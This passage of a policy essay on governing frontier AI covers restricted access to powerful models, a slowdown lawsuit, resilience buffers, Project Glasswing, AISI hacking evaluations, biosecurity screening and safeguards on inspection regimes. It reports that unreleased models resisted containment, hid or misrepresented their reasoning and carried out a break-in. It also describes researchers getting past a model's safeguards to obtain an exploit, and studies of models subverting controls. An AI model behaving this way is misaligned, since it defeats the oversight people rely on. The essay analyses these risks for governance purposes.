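A few companies already have AI that nobody else can use, even without a treaty restricting access. Mills, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous and the claim doesn't quantify the difference, but some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years.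 Unreleased models also carried out the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. According to Mills's sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced have sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some would let outsiders use the models only through products for particular fields, such as business, science and mathematics.

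Control over AI could become centralised because companies are cautious. A company that withholds a dangerous model protects the public from misuse, as Anthropic meant to do when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. But the company also gains the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, and without a licence or treaty it need not answer to a regulator or council for how it uses the model.

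An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Some employees still fear that executives will put profits first. These employees know the models better than any outsider, but like the atomic scientists of 1946, they may have little say in what happens.

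If AI models are as hard to control as some people say, they would be unreliable tools for a coup. A system that deceives the staff who monitor it might deceive a plotter too. That makes a deliberate seizure of power somewhat less likely for now, but only because loss of control is more likely.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

A company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

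Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

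Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. That statement may help the companies as much as it hurts them, since the employees asked for public action instead of a private deal.

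The alleged agreement is unproved. American antitrust law generally distinguishes an agreement between competitors from similar decisions they make independently, and executives who endorse the same idea in public have not necessarily made a deal. But the plaintiffs have identified a real danger, because four companies that could set the pace of AI development by private agreement would have much of the power of licensed developers without being licensed by a government. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "spin out of human control" if such agreements govern its safety.

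But if the law requires every company to decide alone, companies still face pressure to race. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for an exemption, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

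How much a waiver would centralise control would depend on what it allowed. If it let companies share safety test results, they would gain little power over anyone else. If it let them agree on how fast to train new models, the government would give four companies legal protection to decide together how quickly their customers get better AI.

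## Delay and resilience instead of lasting restriction

The public loses less from a delay in releasing AI models if the delay is short and somebody uses it to prepare. Toner bases her alternative to nonproliferation on this idea. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a private model and when it becomes widely available. During this time, governments and companies know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can strengthen society's defences.

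Toner wants to lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of new models and by having testers give earlier warning of what models will be able to do. Developers can keep new models private for a while, as many already do, and governments can support limited efforts to delay wide release. If trials show that a year from now models will be able to help novices make a known pathogen, preparations can start now, even if no release is delayed. Toner thought that trials had already given a clear warning about known pathogens, so this buffer had begun.

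She aims for resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks no matter who has the technology. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could teach the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure what to expect and help them rework their security. They could encourage companies to build the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers have anything as good. They could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

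Toner suggests defending against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and other key materials, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease detection. Governments could also invest in treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and in factories that can quickly increase production. She says she is not an expert in either field and that the lists are only sketches of the kind of effort she has in mind.

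Much of the work of building resilience does not involve AI. Even if a model could design a vaccine in an afternoon, the vaccine would still have to be tested on people and delivered to clinics. Some people argue that defenders can use the newest model against whatever older models make possible, but for this reason that may not be enough, although Toner agrees that it could work in some cases.

She accepts that the plan could fail, either because the buffer is too short or because a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". The plan also does not address loss of control. Societies have long experience of adapting to new weapons in the wrong hands, but they have never lived with machines more capable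 than people. Someone could therefore accept her whole argument about misuse and still want the halt in the MIRI draft agreement.

Toner also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want something close to her own plan. When she questions them, they often turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, and to worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists.

### One bottleneck or many defences

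The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a broader case for resilience in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single bottleneck. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, the protection fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it will have no other defences ready. Resilience relies on many separate defences, so a bank that repairs its software and a laboratory supplier that checks its orders each provide some protection even if the other fails.

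Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and even customers' access to the models that companies run themselves. Officials would have to license the release of models, and could soon control what research people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries. They expect that, without clear limits, demands for restriction will grow as AI improves and return with the next powerful digital technology.

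This is a good challenge to anyone who wants to keep a fixed capability scarce, but some proposals state their limits. The MIRI draft, for example, sets numerical thresholds. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept some restraint. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, and think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. In practice, their position is close to Toner's.

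Advocates of resilience cite the early internet as their main precedent. Worms spread through networks and did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders responded with automatic testing, better browsers and payments for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Some of the testing tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained the most because they had better access to their own systems.

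The precedent is encouraging for cybersecurity, though Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time. It is weaker for biology, because deaths in an epidemic cannot be reversed the way a crashed server can be restored from a backup.

Governments have also done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record "underwhelming" and say the US federal government is not known for being good at the tasks involved. It would have to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies and get warnings to thousands of organisations. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, since a president can do it alone. The difficulty of building resilience helps explain why restriction is tempting, but it is also a serious problem for their proposal. A delay achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare, and an attacker may need only one hospital that failed to act.

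### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a related position in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early disease detection and secure software. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and says the "d" can also stand for decentralisation and democracy. He prefers defences that people can use without handing power to a central authority.

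Toner's plan responds to particular dangers as they become apparent, whereas Buterin describes a lasting preference about what to build. But in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also considers cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, if milder measures such as legal liability proved insufficient. Large-scale AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off a rival's chips while keeping their own running. This would remove one of the worst dangers of remote shut-off, although the three bodies could still stop lawful work everywhere.

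In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) focuses on AI that recognises attacks. Banks already use models that learn what normal payments look like and flag suspicious ones within milliseconds. Nouri wants similar systems for power grids and DNA laboratories, and public help for small utilities and schools that could not set them up alone.

### Nine weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried a version of the adaptation buffer in 2026. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The roughly 50 initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding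 Project Glasswing*, 2026).

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The restriction had lasted nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how soon the release came after the company had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Fable 5 has new safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and pass most of those about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as they do with suspected distillation. Anthropic reported at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Approved defenders received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The buffer before the most dangerous abilities become widely available could therefore continue after the public release, for as long as the classifiers worked.

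However, Anthropic could not decide the length of the buffer alone. On 30 April, 23 days after the Glasswing announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the hardest hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, Digital Today reports. By June, GPT-5.5 was also publicly available.

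Open-weight models matter more, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that they trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. By that estimate, an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview would have appeared between early August and early November. But AISI warns that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

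On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both new models to all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic says that older and weaker models could do the same. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

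Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* complains that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Although this is Anthropic's account, the order itself gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's fear of official control over releases. But the order ended within three weeks, so it doesn't show that such control must keep growing.

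### What defenders repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects and estimated that it was on track to find nearly 3,900 genuine serious flaws. Eighteen days before Fable 5's release, it had reported 530 to the maintainers, who were known to have repaired 75, or 14 per cent of those reported and about 2 per cent of the estimated total. Anthropic notes that many reports were recent and that some repairs go unannounced. But serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, and some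 maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

Companies repairing their own code were faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Repairs also continued long after the nine weeks. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than 1,000 flaws in its core in October alone, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

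A software fix protects nobody until people install it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and attacks had not risen comparably. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It adds that cheap open models had helped make attacks faster and less expensive, but that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses.

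These attacks support the case for resilience, because ordinary security work could have stopped many of them. They also show that organisations leave much of that work undone. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for Britain's exposure (NCSC's *Cyber chief* calls for urgent investment). Delay helps only organisations with the staff and money to use the extra time.

### How fast the threat grew

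AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 (AISI).

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol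 failed every time.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No human defenders were trying to stop the models, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Even so, in less than eight months the best models went from sometimes beating a weak network to reliably beating a hardened one.

AISI also measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months, and newer models have since exceeded the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the February rate, the best models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long after a seven-month buffer. By the time defenders had prepared for one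 generation of models, a considerably stronger one would therefore be in use.

The buffers now overlap. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards in mid-November, about a week after AISI began its tests. If open-weight models again trail by four to seven months, anyone could download a similar model between March and June 2027. The Zero Energy result gives companies with well-secured networks good reason to prepare, which is the kind of forecast Toner wants. Many other companies are still repairing weaknesses that attackers have exploited for years.

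Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attacks to grow because he thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital cannot risk letting an untested agent change its systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is testing frontier models in its cyber defence.

### Removing the knowledge from the model

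A developer could also restrict what a model can do by leaving dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of its training data. The developer would not have to monitor users by reading their prompts or checking their identities, and the restriction would carry over to copies of the model.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data might do little to prevent hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A developer cannot remove those skills without making the model much less useful. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material.

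The method may work better for biology, where a developer could leave out specialised pathogen knowledge that most users never need. It would still depend on every capable developer agreeing to leave that knowledge out.

### When attacking is cheaper than defending

The hardest objection to resilience is that some attacks may always cost less than any defence. One person might release a pathogen for a few thousand dollars, while protecting a country against it could cost billions. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument about biology and infrastructure.

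*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, favours measures that block or repair harm over restricting what AI can do, because restrictions also hinder legitimate users. But it argues that restriction is most justified when the harm would be especially severe, other measures would work poorly and developers can limit access in a targeted way. AI help with making a contagious pathogen could meet all three conditions.

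Supporters of resilience can reply that a defence is worthwhile if it costs less than the damage it prevents, even if it costs more than the attack, and that a country can spend far more than a terrorist can. One defence may also stop many attacks. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and a single repair can protect every device that installs it. A company with access to GPT-6.2 Astra could pay roughly $168 to attack its own network before a criminal did, though repairing any flaws it found would cost more.

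The reply is convincing for most cyberattacks but less so for a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Stockpiled masks would help but might not be enough. Then a short delay would only postpone the disaster, and a permanent restriction on AI would become harder to enforce every year. Governments may do better to focus on the physical work of making the pathogen. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, however good the instructions are. Governments can control some of those without controlling AI, but they would also have to check on people.

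### Resilience also involves monitoring

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it from a digital sequence. Before making it, a company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that anyone ordering something dangerous has a legitimate reason. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, included rules to encourage such screening. Nouri would add AI that could halt production if it detected toxin genes or unusual combinations.

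Disease surveillance ranges from testing a town's sewage, which doesn't identify individuals, to tracing everyone an infected person has met. Other defences also involve monitoring people, including Anthropic's staged release. Quartz (2026) reports that the company keeps all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks, even for business customers who had negotiated that it would keep nothing. Anthropic says it logs all staff access to the data and does not train models on it.

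| Measure | What it reveals | Whom it affects | What abuse becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | The sequences and who wants them | Laboratories and companies that buy DNA | Stealing unpublished research or refusing a legitimate customer |
| Testing sewage | Which diseases are present in an area | Everyone in the area, without names | Stigmatising a neighbourhood |
| Tracing contacts | Illnesses, movements and meetings | Patients and the people they met | Tracking people for other reasons |
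| Defensive AI on a network | Logins, traffic and sometimes messages | An organisation's staff and customers | Spying on employees |
| Keeping AI conversations for 30 days | Questions, plans and worries | Everyone who uses the model | Searching for dissent or business secrets |

Screening DNA orders is much less intrusive than screening chatbot prompts. It affects far fewer people, and an order reveals what a customer wants to make, whereas a chatbot conversation can reveal almost anything. The check also happens closer to the harmful act, so it produces fewer false suspicions than software that tries to tell a novelist's question from a terrorist's. Sewage testing covers as many people as mass surveillance but reveals almost nothing about each of them. Contact tracing can be more revealing than anything an AI company does, though a government can limit it to an outbreak and delete the records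 afterwards.

But DNA screening could become more intrusive. An attacker can split an order among several companies, which would have to share customer information to detect it. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA. If those machines become cheap and capable enough to make dangerous sequences, screening orders at a few companies will no longer be enough, and screening will have to be built into the machines.

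## Safeguards against abuse of a monitoring regime

A list of who ordered which DNA sequence can help the police find a terrorist or help a company steal a rival's research. Officials could misuse registers of chips and logs of training runs in similar ways. Governments can reduce that danger with at least nine safeguards, though each makes the monitoring somewhat less effective.

| Safeguard | Abuse it should prevent | What it costs in effectiveness |
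|---|---|---|
| A narrow written mandate | Using the powers for another purpose | Inspectors cannot act on a new danger until members change the text |
| Exemption of small users | Harassing students, hobbyists and small firms | Dangerous work can continue below the limit |
| Collecting only what the rule requires | Espionage, and later searches of stored data | Inspectors may discard a clue that seemed irrelevant |
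| Separating those who watch from those who punish | Exaggerating a violation to justify action | A slower response |
| Warrants from a judge the host state accepts | Searches without good grounds | Delay, and a risk that someone warns the target |
| Equal inspection of the powerful | Strong states policing everyone but themselves | The strong may refuse to join |
| Published audits | Abuse that continues because outsiders don't know of it | Reports can help cheats and rival developers |
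| Whistleblower protection | Insiders keeping quiet about abuse | Some reports will be false or expose real secrets |
| Expiry unless renewed | Powers that outlast the danger | A cheat can wait for the end date |

### Writing down what inspectors may do

The inspected side can cite a written mandate when officials go too far. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's two newest models shows why this matters. War on the Rocks notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Because the order came without a stated reason, outsiders could not rule out that the earlier dispute played a part.

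The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a member requesting a challenge inspection to name the site, the provision it thinks the other country has broken and the grounds for its suspicion, according to the treaty rules reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

A mandate can still fail when national governments carry it out. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets worldwide standards against money laundering and terrorist finance. Its Recommendation 8, which dates from 2001, is meant to stop terrorists from using charities to raise or move money. According to the Turkish civil society centre STGM, national laws based on it harmed civil society groups in many countries, including Turkey, and did the most damage to collecting and distributing aid.

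FATF (2023) acknowledged that countries had misapplied Recommendation 8, preventing some organisations from continuing legitimate work. It began studying the problem in 2021, after earlier clarifications had left "serious issues". FATF also admitted to a "chilling effect" on charitable and humanitarian work in a statement from its October 2023 meeting, quoted in Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Plenary approves revision of Recommendation 8 and new best practices*.

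The revision wrote limits into Recommendation 8 itself, which now covers only organisations that meet FATF's definition. Governments must assess which of these terrorists might really exploit, and FATF expects that to be a small portion. Governments need not make charities carry out the customer checks that banks do. The new guidance also includes examples of bad practice for the first time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates best practices on combating the abuse of NPOs* (2023), so a charity can show a minister what the rule does not require. But FATF cannot strike down a national law, and a government that wants to silence its critics can find another excuse.

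The MIRI draft agreement is open to the same problem. As Scher notes, it requires only that each member "prohibits and prevents" restricted research and says little about how. A treaty could list things that members may not do in its name, such as prosecuting a student for coursework or interrogating a critic of the government's AI policy.

FATF's narrower definition resembles an exemption for small users of AI, such as the MIRI draft's exemption for small clusters. Such an exemption stops protecting small users if officials keep lowering its limit as computing gets cheaper. A treaty could therefore require a larger majority to lower the limit than to raise it. That would protect hobbyists, but it would have a considerable drawback, because a small cluster is enough for much of the research that makes training cheaper.

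### Managed access

Inspectors find it hardest to collect only what a rule requires when they arrive at short notice and the host may be hiding something. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, which lets the host conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons if it tries to show by other means that they are unrelated.

The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The team may not include anyone from the accusing or accused state. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The two sides can negotiate the site's boundary, but the inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of arriving.

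The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. It can let the inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of opening them all. For anything it hides, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the object or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, avoid recording unrelated facts and keep nothing that turns out to be irrelevant.

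Some of these rules would suit a data centre. Software that reports only whether a training run exceeded the limit would resemble a test for a banned chemical, and inspectors could pick racks of chips at random as they now pick buildings. But a host allowed to log off its computers could hide what AI inspectors had come to see. The convention also exempts staff from searches as they leave, so someone could walk out with a model's weights on a drive. Including the notice period, the host could have five days to arrange this.

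The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline and exit searches narrow that gap, but they place every employee under suspicion. Tamper-evident logs would be less intrusive and would still show a break if a host wiped its computers.

Scher notes that no country has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, and no member requested one even after the convention's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The right may deter some cheating even unused, but nobody has tested the rules for surprise visits against a host determined to deceive.

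### Who may order a search and who may act on the result

Inspectors who choose their own targets can harass a rival country's laboratories. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of properties, files and computers. A national authority might be lenient with its own country's laboratories, while a foreign one might overreach.

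The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host state to give inspectors the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches, but the state may not use those rules to conceal a violation. Australia's chemical weapons law (Australian Government, 2014) provides for warrants and managed access, and makes it an offence to lie in a warrant application.

If inspectors needed a warrant from a judge acceptable to the host state, the host could make the safeguard useless by rejecting every candidate, so members would have to accept a panel of judges when they joined. A judge who heard only the inspectors' side, in secret, might approve almost every request. Warrants also require grounds for suspicion, which inspectors looking for an unknown project often lack.

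A body separate from the inspectors should decide what happens after a search, because inspectors who can also punish have a reason to find violations. But inspectors without that power may be unable to act on a correct warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, under which the evaluator of a model could not block its deployment. Such an evaluator has little to gain from exaggerating a danger, but it also cannot stop a company from deploying a model that the evaluator has correctly found to be dangerous.

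A compromise would let inspectors freeze a training run for a few days while a separate body decided what to do. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal for compulsory model testing from the US think tank Third Way, would similarly put a time limit on any decision to block a model's release and make the decision reversible as far as possible.

Powerful countries must also accept inspection, or they can use the regime to police everyone else. The preamble to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, ties the treaty's stability to verifying the compliance of "all Parties". But strong states often write exceptions for themselves. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a similar veto. A treaty could remove this veto by choosing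 some inspection sites at random, but the two countries might then refuse to sign.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders who work much like resident inspectors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work there with access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic says it cannot publish all the evidence about safety because some would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it wants evaluators to examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

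Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

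Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The difference may be due to the subject, since the details of how a company speeds up its research are among its most valuable secrets. An international inspectorate would face the same difficulty, because the host would often most want to hide the evidence that inspectors most needed.

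OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and waiting periods before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a planned four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

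Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The restrictions reduce what outsiders can learn about unrelated work, but they also limit what they can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Evaluators who are allowed to collect only what a rule requires may never see such a problem.

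An international inspectorate could copy the rule about redactions. The host could remove secrets from a report, but the inspectors would always be allowed to say that it had done so and whether their conclusion depended on the missing evidence. Apollo obtained a similar right from OpenAI to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". A treaty could go further and let a few inspectors from neutral countries read the unredacted report.

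Inspectors' actions need a public record too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends a register of decisions made with frontier AI systems, in which governments may classify an entry's content but not its existence. An inspectorate could keep a similar register of its searches and shut-off orders. Citizens would then know, for example, that officials had stopped 40 computing jobs in a year, even if they could not learn which ones.

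The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and the company can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. These are good reasons to give treaty inspectors their own budget and offices, and a legal right of access. But Gyges goes too far in denying that METR is any check. If Anthropic expelled it after a critical report, METR could publicise the expulsion, and regulators and customers would have reason to worry.

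Embedded inspectors also have no obvious role in overseeing open-weight models. *Who Can Say No?* points out that once the weights are public, there is no company for an inspector to work inside.

### Whistleblowers and expiry dates

Whistleblowers can expose abuse by inspectors as well as the secret AI projects that earlier proposals for rewards and asylum were meant to uncover. Scher cites a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The resulting file, nicknamed the "family jewels", recorded that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and spied on journalists. The public learned about some of it only because a newspaper published a story the next year, after which Congress investigated. An inspector who discovers spying therefore needs a way to report it to someone outside the inspectorate.

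Scher also proposes that AI companies regularly submit statements that no forbidden research is under way, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions. An inspectorate could ask its own staff to sign statements that they have passed nothing to their home governments. This would not stop a committed spy, but an organised operation like the alleged one in Iraq would require several people to lie in writing. Whistleblowing still fails when secrecy laws make honest reports a crime, or when everyone involved approves of the abuse.

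An expiry date forces supporters of a power to defend it again after the original alarm has faded. Expiry dates have a mixed record. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which the NSA used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the expanded power lapse in March 2020. The deadlines gave opponents regular chances to change the law, but Congress took 14 years to end its most criticised use.

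Expiry would be riskier for a treaty meant to last decades. If renewal needed the consent of both members of a two-country council, either could end the whole regime by doing nothing. A safer design would let the most intrusive powers, such as interviews with former researchers, expire while the register of large data centres continued.

### Martin and Kelly's model

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Their model covers how AI is developed as well as the finished product, which suits the problems that Apollo describes. Combining the three measures also matters for preventing abuse, because with verification alone, two governments could be the only ones to know what inspectors learn. Reporting would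 make the findings available to others, and independent auditors could check the inspectors' own conduct if their remit allowed it.

The model relies on governments wanting to cooperate. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether this is true depends on how each country values the possible outcomes.

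Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values both sides holding back at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, both sides racing at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Holding back is then the better choice if *p* is above two-thirds. A credible audit that raised *p* from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore switch the country's decision from racing to holding back. But if the country valued racing alone at 5, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and an audit could help only if it made secret racing impossible or led to a penalty.

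A government needs less coercion to stay in an agreement if it considers restraint to be in its own interest. The regime could then have stronger safeguards, including an easier exit, but a government that hopes to win the AI race has a strong incentive to exploit those safeguards.

### Can a government drop the safeguards and keep the equipment?

The strongest objection to relying on safeguards is that the governments that create them can also remove them. A legislature can repeal a mandate, a president can ignore a judge and a council can extend an expiry date. The cameras, registers and tracking chips would remain after the safeguards were gone, and a new government could use them without paying for them or persuading anyone to install them. Bostrom calls the extreme case "turnkey totalitarianism".

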